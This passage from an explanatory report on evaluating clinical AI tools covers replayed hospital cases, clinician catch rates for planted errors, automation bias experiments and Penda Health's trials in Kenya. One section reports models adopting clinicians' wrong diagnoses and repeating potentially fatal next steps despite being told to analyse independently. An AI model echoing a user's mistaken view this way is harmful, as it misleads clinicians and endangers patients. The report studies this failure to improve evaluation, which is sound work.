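The results also depend on when evaluators release the evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated the Chinese hospital cases with the complete record available from the start. By the AI judge's ratings, the systems got the final diagnosis right about as often (77.8%, compared with 77.4% when the record was released in stages). But the share of runs with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, and about half of the intermediate decisions relied on results that didn't exist yet at that point in the stay. An evaluator who tests the triage tool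 on finished records could likewise give it a blood result that arrived an hour after the nurse had to choose a level.

### Why catching an error is not yet absorbing it

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone objects to a decision. They stopped each of 150 runs at what the judge had identified as its first error, then continued it in four ways: with no feedback, with an instruction to reconsider that said only that the decision had not been accepted, with a structured correction that explained the problem and the right action, and with the same correction in ordinary prose.

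The bare rejection resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next decision, barely more than the 24.0% resolved without feedback. The structured correction resolved 73.6% and the prose version 72.6%, so the improvement came from the correction's content rather than its format.

But within the next two decisions, new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problems followed 30.2% of the structured corrections and 19.7% of the bare rejections. The difference of 10.5 percentage points is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system may keep applying a correction after new evidence has made it out of date. In support of this, claims not backed by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. By a rough calculation, such claims account for only about a third of the 10.5-point difference. The rest may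 have other causes, such as the system recommending more treatments and tests after a correction, which would give it more opportunities for error.

Reviewers still have reason to explain why they reject an output. After a structured correction, 39.6% of the runs recovered safely, meaning that the system fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and caused no new potentially unsafe problem within two decisions. After a bare rejection, at most 15.0% did, because only that share met the easier standard of a safe and defensible next decision.

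In the two-step triage tool, the nurse might see that a patient is struggling to breathe, reject level 4 and enter level 2. Her correction fixes the level, but the symptom list still lacks breathlessness. If the tool uses the same list ten minutes later to suggest tests, it may leave out a chest X-ray, and the doctor who reads the suggestions won't know that the nurse has already found a problem. Evaluators of a tool that advises repeatedly therefore need to follow the case for several steps after each correction.

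A language model wrote the experiment's corrections, and the clinicians rated only 72% of them as fully valid. The clinicians also confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed first errors. Among those 84, though, structured corrections had a slightly larger advantage in resolving the error (54 percentage points instead of about 49), and the difference in new problems was about the same.

### How far the raters agreed

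All these figures depend on judgements of harm, on which the raters often disagreed. The table shows agreement among the three clinical raters (Krippendorff's alpha) and between the AI judge and the clinicians' final labels (Cohen's kappa). For both measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Final diagnosis | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the clinical raters | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
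| AI judge and clinicians | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In a separate pilot, all ten raters scored the same 50 errors. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm, and 0.04, barely better than chance, on whether it was unacceptable.

The AI judge also rated harm much more severely than the clinicians did. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' final labels, and the clinicians gave a lower harm score to 71% of the decisions the judge rated severe. Using the judge's labels alone would have raised the main result for the Chinese hospital from 55% to about 77%. A hospital that uses a language model to rate harm should have clinicians check a sample of the ratings before relying on the total.

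Disagreement among clinicians matters more here than for a single decision, because one mistaken rating is enough to make a whole run count as unsafe. Suppose the final labels wrongly called 10% of safe decisions unsafe. About a third of the runs with four safe decisions would then appear to contain an unsafe one (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Taking the middle of three scores reduces this problem but can't remove a bias that the raters share, such as hindsight, since they all knew the final diagnosis. If the raters missed harm, that would make the rate too low, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 55%. The confidence interval accounts only for the sampling of runs, not for disagreement about what counts as harm.

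### From replayed cases to real patients

The harm to the 55% of correctly diagnosed patients is only potential, because nobody used the AI's outputs in care. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the labels as rates of patient harm. Many of the failures were omissions, and a cardiologist who always orders a particular drug will probably order it whether or not the AI mentions it. The omission harms the patient only if the doctor relies on the tool to remind her, or reads it as advice against the drug. A replay can't measure how often clinicians would notice the problem.

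The replay also gave the systems help they might not have in practice. The real doctors had already ordered tests and treated the patients, and the systems saw the results at later stages. If an AI failed to recommend a crucial heart scan, it could still read the scan a day later and get the diagnosis right. In a hospital that followed its advice, there might have been no scan to read. The real doctors' work therefore concealed some of the systems' errors, much as the oxygen reading concealed the missing symptom. But when only the AI recommended a sensible test, there was no result for it to use, so it couldn't benefit from recommending it.

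The choice of systems and patients also limits the result. Data rules prevented the commercial models from being run on MIMIC-IV, so the 76.2% for that dataset comes from smaller models that the researchers could run themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only on the Chinese hospital cases, is probably closer to what a hospital would buy. It reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. All the MIMIC-IV patients had survived without intensive care, so the study provides little evidence about the sickest patients, for whom a delay could matter most.

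Most importantly, Chen and colleagues didn't report how the real doctors' unaided decisions would have scored on the same scale. The raters were so strict about omissions that the doctors might also have done badly. A hospital could make this comparison by replaying its own records in stages and having raters score its doctors' decisions alongside the tool's.

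## Measuring how many errors clinicians catch

Chen and colleagues replayed their hospital cases without clinicians, so nobody could reject the unsafe advice. To learn how much of it clinicians would reject, evaluators have to show them wrong outputs and record what they do.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

In a seeded-error test, evaluators mix wrong outputs with correct ones and count how many of the wrong outputs the reviewers correct. For the triage tool, they should use errors it made in the component test, because an invented error, such as level 5 for a man who can hardly breathe, may be too easy to spot. A panel rates the potential harm of each error beforehand so that evaluators can report separate catch rates for mild and severe errors.

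Evaluators can plant errors in past cases on a training copy of the records system, but they should not plant them in the care of real patients. Using past cases works well for scans, because a radiologist can read last year's scan just as she would read today's. It works less well for triage, because a nurse can't see from a record that the patient is grey and sweating. Unless the hospital uses actors or video, the test will understate how many errors its nurses catch.

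The nurses should know that they are in a study and that the tool can be wrong, but not which outputs the evaluators have changed or how many. They should also work with the queue and interruptions of a normal shift. Afterwards, the evaluators should tell them which outputs were false, so that nobody goes back to work having learned something wrong.

For each test case, evaluators randomly choose which nurses see the correct output, which see the wrong one, and which work without the tool. For heart attacks without chest pain, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

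| What the nurse sees | Final level correct | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 70% | Unaided baseline |
| Correct output | 92% | Wrongful override rate of 8% |
| Wrong output | 45% | Catch rate of 45% |

These nurses get 70% of the cases right by themselves and 45% right when the tool is wrong (the catch rate), so a wrong output lowers their accuracy by 25 percentage points. A correct output raises it by 22. For this class of patient, the tool improves the nurses' accuracy only if it is right more than 53% of the time (25 / 47).

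The catch rate means little without the wrongful override rate, since a nurse who overrode everything would catch every error. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A suspicious nurse who catches 90% of the errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct levels leaves about 53 patients with the wrong level, slightly more than if nobody had reviewed the tool's output. A more trusting nurse who catches 60% and wrongly overrides 1% leaves about 30. The suspicious nurse may still be safer if the errors she catches are dangerous and the ones she introduces are mostly needless upgrades, so evaluators need the severity ratings too.

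Evaluators should also time each decision. If checking the tool's output takes an extra minute per patient, a nurse who sees 60 patients spends an extra hour of the shift on checking, and people in the waiting room wait longer.

### Why reviewers do better when errors are common

If the tool is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, a realistic test needs 2,000 cases to include 100 errors. Even then, a measured catch rate of 70% would have a confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79%, and a wider one once evaluators account for each nurse having seen several of the errors. Experimenters often plant errors in a third or a half of the cases instead, so that they need far fewer cases.

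But a nurse who meets many errors has good reason to be more suspicious. Suppose a patient's colour is slightly off, and that nurses notice this vague sign five times as often when the tool is wrong as when it is right. If the tool's error rate is *e*, the chance that it is wrong about this patient is:

**P(wrong, given the sign) = 5e / (5e + 1 − e)**

The chance is 9% if the error rate is 2%, and 68% if the error rate is 30%. The same nurse, equally skilled and seeing the same patient, might reasonably accept the output in the first case and override it in the second.

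Attention also affects how many errors clinicians catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. A nurse with eight patients waiting will tend to look where she expects errors, but if she knows that someone has planted some, she will expect them everywhere.

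A simulation can also underestimate how many errors reviewers catch in practice, because they may be less careful when no patient can be harmed. And reviewers who came to trust a tool in earlier use can keep trusting it through a run of errors, as may have happened with the mammogram readers Alberdi and colleagues tested in 2004.

A test should start with a long stretch of ordinary cases in which the tool performs as it normally does. Evaluators who can't test at a realistic error rate could test at two or three higher rates, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. If clinicians catch a larger share of errors as the error rate rises, the hospital should expect them to catch a smaller share in practice than in any of the tests.

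### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues relied heavily on suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

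| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which should have made the readers more watchful than they would be with a good product. But they were rating images for an experiment, and a rating that is off by one category may not change a woman's care. The table also has no results for readers without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the readers would have got wrong anyway.

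The content of advice may affect clinicians more than whether it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the investigators put deliberate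 errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each participant had received.

The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures include the three unaltered cases. If both groups performed equally well on those, the leading diagnosis in the flawed-advice group was correct in only about 62% of the altered cases.

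Every physician in the comparison group received correct advice, though, and none worked without advice. The experiment therefore can't separate two groups of physicians. Some may have abandoned a diagnosis they would have reached alone, which left them worse off than in ordinary practice. Others may not have known the answer anyway and only missed out on help.

Other work suggests that wrong AI advice does mislead clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its baseline. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured the effect more directly by having 46 physicians answer the same cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when physicians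 had been right alone and the model's advice was wrong, they kept their correct answer only 64.6% of the time (confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

A hospital that saw only the 12-point gain would probably buy the tool, and might be right to. But it wouldn't know that its physicians were giving up correct answers in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted them.

There is little evidence on the effect of time pressure. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias, meaning errors that participants would probably not have made without the AI, at a frequency of about 7%. It found no change in that frequency under time pressure, though there may have been too few of these errors to detect one. When the errors did occur, time pressure seemed to move participants further towards the AI's wrong output.

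### The 67 harmful recommendations in Kenya

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians responded to wrong advice that researchers had not planted. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a GPT-4o tool to the records system at 16 of them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. Clinicians could press a button to send their notes on a patient to the model, then follow or ignore its advice.

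A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), which they rated as major concerns in 37 visits and minor ones in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, which add up to the widely cited figure of 67 out of 115. They did not act on it in the other 48.

The catch rate was 42% (confidence interval 33% to 51%) if partial adoption counts as a miss, and 78% if it counts as a catch. The main results don't show whether clinicians caught more of the major concerns than of the minor ones, which a hospital would most want to know.

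The 67 cases also can't all be counted as the AI misleading a clinician. When the investigators re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the treatment appeared in the final record because the clinician had chosen it, and the AI failed to correct the mistake but didn't cause it. Nobody has reported how many of the 67 cases were of this kind.

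This also affects Agweyu and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. They report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% appears to be the 118 visits in which the clinician's changes fully or partly removed a risk, out of 547 visits with a risk in the original notes. If so, a clinician had to change her plan to be counted as following beneficial advice, but could sometimes be counted as following harmful advice without changing it. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all visits, so a general tendency to leave plans unchanged could explain much of the gap.

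The bigger loss probably came from clinicians ignoring good advice. In 420 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan from their original notes, and the tool had given helpful guidance in 362 of those visits. In a later Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinicians at least partly followed the advice in 77% of 1,000 reviewed alerts, so they may respond more to advice that interrupts them than to advice they have to request.

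Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful recommendations. However, Penda's own quality team did the reviews, using follow-up records and incident reports, and may have missed patients who got worse and went to another clinic. Even with perfect follow-up, finding no harm in 67 patients would be compatible with a true harm rate of about 1 in 22. The harm ratings are also uncertain, because only a tenth of the visits had a second reviewer and one reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 major concerns.

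### When the clinician's opinion changes the AI's answer

The Kenyan tool read the clinician's notes before it gave its advice, which may help explain why it endorsed some of her mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested how strongly a clinician's stated view affects a model. The researchers gave 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models, in 21 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first received the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, plus an instruction to do its own analysis.

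Despite the instruction, the models' answers became more like the clinician's. With an expert's notes, the share of answers containing at least three of the clinician's recommended next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often, on average. But the expert's list included the correct diagnosis, so the models may have copied from it.

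When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, the model used in the Kenyan clinics, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

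The misleading notes also contained next steps that clinicians had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that could have led to death. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%.

Suppose the triage nurse types "anxious, probably a panic attack" and the tool then proposes level 4. She may take this as a second opinion that confirms her own, when it is partly based on her own, so the formula for overlapping errors doesn't apply. Evaluators can measure the effect by running each case three times: with no clinician's view, with a correct one and with a wrong one. They should use the exact text that the product sends to the model, since a free-text note may contain a nurse's suspicion that nobody thought of as an opinion.

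Developers can reduce the problem. The researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and that of moderately harmful ones from 54.6% to 23.0%. But running a model 20 times costs more, and the filter could also remove good advice that the model gives only occasionally. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure was cheaper, and in the three models tested it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes while keeping the benefit of expert ones. The simplest protection, where the product allows it, is to withhold the clinician's opinion until the model has answered.

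### Reviewers who had already seen the AI's ratings

The AI's ratings can also influence the clinicians who review them, which can distort the measured catch rate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, evaluated a system that rates lesions in photographs of the mouth as red (a specialist should see the patient), yellow (follow-up) or green (no action). Staff without specialist training photographed 602 people at screening events in eastern Taiwan in 2025. Three specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable images, knowing how the AI had rated them.

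The AI flagged 68 lesions as red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of these as high-risk. They also found four other high-risk lesions, two that the AI had missed completely and two that it had rated yellow or green. The AI's sensitivity was therefore 75% (12 of 16), with a confidence interval of 50.5% to 89.8%.

The specialists seem to have caught all four dangerous misses, but their true catch rate may have been below 100% because their judgement was also the reference standard. If they and the AI overlooked the same lesion, it was counted as a correct result and could not be detected from the data. Four such lesions would lower the AI's sensitivity to 60% (12 of 20) and the specialists' catch rate to 50% (4 of 8).

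The published counts are somewhat reassuring because all three specialists had classified each of the four lesions as high-risk before they conferred. If specialists often missed such lesions at random, there would probably be some that only one or two of them had found. But all three had seen the same AI ratings, and a green rating could have led them all to look less closely at the same image. Liu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the agreement between the AI and the specialists. They also didn't have biopsies for every lesion.

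A better design would have other specialists read a random sample of the images without seeing the AI's ratings. Evaluators could also add photographs of biopsy-confirmed cancers, each labeled with a green rating, and count how many the reviewers caught. Then at least some of the correct answers would not depend on the reviewers.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Hospitals can ask clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the tool's. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance. It also records the unaided baseline, as Amoei and colleagues propose.

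A nurse who enters her own triage level before seeing the tool's may cling to it when she is wrong and the tool is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians got the AI's opinion first and others got it second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, which suggests that AI still helps clinicians who commit themselves first. Triage seems the most promising place to start, because the nurse has to assess the patient anyway and entering her level first would probably take only a few seconds.

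### Showing the evidence

Showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's output may not help them spot errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with written cases and systematically biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. It also describes an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

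In the experiment with 46 physicians, they followed the model's advice more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

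If citations make clinicians more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong, their value depends on whether the clinician or the model is wrong more often. In Amoei and colleagues' worked example, only the clinician was wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases and only the model in 60. Citations would help clinicians correct about 34 more of their own errors (80 × 0.43) but lead them to accept about 34 more of the model's (60 × 0.57). Accuracy would stay the same, but harm might not, because the two sets of errors could differ in severity.

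*Trusting the Tool* suggests a likely reason for the mixed results, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A citation makes advice look sounder, but a busy physician may not open the paper and read it to check. The triage tool would do better to show the nurse something she can check at a glance, such as "pulse 72, no breathlessness recorded". If the man in front of her is gasping, she can see at once that the tool has the wrong information.

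### Warnings and second reviewers

A hospital can also direct the reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

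This is encouraging, but the trial tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible. The warnings may also have looked better than they would in use, because the investigators planted the errors and there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. Other models may well share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, as when all seven systems in ClinEdge missed the same fracture. The traffic light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT had actually made.

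Another option is to send a case to a second clinician whenever the nurse and the tool disagree, provided that each has judged it separately. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the second clinician would review 140 of 1,000 cases, and each would contain an error by either the first clinician or the model. If the first clinician and the model made the same mistake in the 15 cases where both were wrong, she would see none of those 15. Sending her a random 5% of the remaining 860 cases would add fewer than one of them on average. The hospital would need to choose the extra cases by risk instead, for instance every patient over 50 with jaw pain, nausea or breathlessness whom both the nurse and the tool had placed at level 4 or 5.

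## Testing the whole system in routine care

Once the hospital has measured how often its triage tool is wrong and how many of those errors its nurses catch, it can predict how many patients will end up at the wrong triage level. It will have more trouble predicting whether patients will do better, because the right level helps only if a bed is free and the treatment works. To find out, the hospital has to use the tool on real patients, preferably in steps that expose few of them until it has found the worst faults.

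### From a silent run to a supervised launch

In a silent run, the tool works on live data but staff don't see its output. The triage nurse assigns levels as usual, and evaluators later compare them with the levels the tool would have proposed. Unlike a component test on old records, this shows how the tool performs on data as they arrive, when a patient's temperature, for example, may not have been taken yet. The nurse's levels also provide an unaided baseline for the same patients.

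*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study that compared a model's forecasts of hospital admission with those of more than 500 triage nurses over nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no significant gain in accuracy, so the nurses seem to have had little information useful for forecasting admissions that the model lacked. A nurse might still be the only one to notice that a particular patient is grey and sweating, but one such patient would hardly change an average over nearly 50,000 visits.

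In a simulation, clinicians use the tool on past or acted cases. Besides measuring the catch rate, this can show whether the tool fits into their work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes what Penda Health learned while testing the second version of its tool, AI Consult. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, but the second reads their notes automatically and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that they may open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge.

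Penda first considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it, so Penda decided to run the check each time the clinician finished a part of the record. In another early version, closing one red alert could trigger the next before the clinician had finished typing.

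Some faults appear only when a tool is launched. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful, a problem nobody had seen in earlier testing. Penda found the delay by sending staff to watch clinicians at work, then rewrote the code so that answers took under three seconds on average. A hospital launching a triage tool could start with a few nurses on day shifts, have a senior nurse check every triage level within the hour, and agree beforehand on what would make it stop the launch.

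Early audits can be too reassuring. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. Agweyu and colleagues later found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits with that version. At that rate, and with the same definition of harm, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. So either the two teams defined harmful advice differently, or the tool or its use changed. Major concerns alone occurred in 2.5% of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none was about 8%, so luck could explain why the audit found no major concerns.

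### Choosing the comparison

The easiest comparison is between care before and after a tool's launch. Taylor and colleagues made this comparison for a triage tool in three US emergency departments, apparently the one that Levin and colleagues describe. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that the tool uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and not a language model. According to iatroX's summary of the results from 174,648 visits, the share of critical care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

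This is probably the most relevant result for the hospital in the running example, because it concerns real nurses using a real tool. If nurses had been missing about 21% of critical patients and now miss about 17%, they miss about a fifth fewer. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the number of free beds, could also have shortened the wait. Nurses can also identify more critical patients by putting more people at level 2, so the figure needs to be read alongside the over-triage rate. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) rates the evidence as "good", one step below the top, which seems a little generous for a comparison with no control group from the same period.

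A controlled trial runs care with the AI tool and care without it over the same period. The control arm should get the care the hospital would otherwise give, including any simpler aids it already has. Penda's clinics had used rule-based reminders since about 2019, and within a year adherence to guidelines had risen from 40% to over 90%. A language model has less room to improve care there than in a clinic with no reminders.

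When a chatbot advises the public, the whole system is the chatbot and the person using it. Bean and colleagues tested members of the public with chatbots and found that they were much less accurate than the models were on their own. Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM project also did not use some of its good advice. A trial of a public chatbot should therefore compare people who have it with people who use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

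### Why trials randomise clinicians

Randomising patients would give the most even groups, but a nurse can't forget what she has learned from the tool. If the tool proposes level 2 for three women with an aching jaw, she will probably examine the fourth more carefully, even if that patient is in the control arm. Trialists call this contamination, and it makes the two arms look more alike than they should. Randomising nurses avoids most of it, although nurses still talk to one another. One Penda clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

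Contamination reduces a trial's power considerably. Suppose a tool cuts bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%, but a fifth of the control patients get the same benefit because their clinicians have adopted practices they learned from the tool. The control rate falls to 1.9%, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, and the trial needs about 50% more patients to keep the same power.

In an emergency department, patients in both arms of a trial share the same beds. If nurses with the tool over-triage, their patients will take beds from those in the control arm, who then wait longer. That delay would make ordinary care look worse than it is. To measure the delay the tool causes, researchers would have to randomise whole departments, or switch the tool on or off for whole weeks at a time.

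Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so another patient of that clinician adds less information than a patient of a different one. Trialists therefore multiply the number of patients they would otherwise need by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between those patients' outcomes. The same formula corrects for repeated answers to one test case. With 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5.

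### Penda's 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Penda could therefore measure how often clinicians without the tool ended a visit with an unresolved red alert, and how much difference seeing the alerts made. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians.

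At first the tool made very little difference. Clinicians with and without it left red alerts unresolved in about 35% to 40% of visits. In March, Penda began a campaign in which colleagues coached one another and clinicians saw how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results for the main period, which began on 1 March. The reductions are relative, and the error rates are calculated from those reductions and the published number of visits needed to avert one error.

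| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Approximate rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41%) | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19%) | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 57% and 49% |

These gains are worthwhile if they are real. In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and could have been due to chance. A hospital that bought the same software but skipped the coaching shouldn't expect the March results.

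But the physician raters judged written records, and the tool's alerts led clinicians to write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician without the tool who examined a child's ears but didn't record it might have been marked as making an error, while an alert might have led a clinician with the tool to record the same exam. This could explain some of the improvement, especially in history-taking. It's less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool prescribed fewer wrong medicines. The raters also disagreed a lot about which visits contained errors (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the work, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

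Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such reports can also make poor care look good. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), presumably because many had come for a prescription and got one.

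Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group, and found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Each group had one death. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts weren't reliably visible then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A component test would have scored the model's advice here as a success.

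The other death shows a difficulty with silent runs. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician in the control group, where red alerts were hidden. The alerts had recommended a closer look at the heart and lungs, though showing them might not have saved this patient. A hospital should decide before a silent run whether anyone will read the output in time to act on it. If someone does, patients are safer, but the run no longer shows what unaided clinicians would have done.

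### The 2026 trial

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients for longer and reached nearly all of them. It took place at 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The investigators randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which arm each patient was in.

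The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians who did not know which trial arm the patient was in separately judged each possible failure.

The model was GPT-4o, several generations older than the GPT-5.6 Sol that Chen and colleagues tested. The paper calls it the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong. Evaluators should record the exact version and the dates it was in use, because otherwise readers can't tell which model produced a result.

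Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

The written records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, both for diagnosis and for treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. Prescribing did not clearly improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians prescribed or withheld antibiotics correctly for 61 of 145 (42%) in the AI arm and 79 of 170 (46%) in the control arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

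Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It started four days after the 2025 rollout ended, and the first version of the tool had been in use across the network since 2024. Some control clinicians had therefore probably used AI Consult before and kept the habits they learned from it. A configuration error also gave some of them access during the trial, but the 45 recorded violations were too few to matter much. The investigators added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching and rankings had accompanied the better results in 2025.

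Fourteen days may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who a Penda clinician thought had a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and if his stuffy nose had cleared up within two weeks, his visit might have counted as a success under the trial's definition.

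### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

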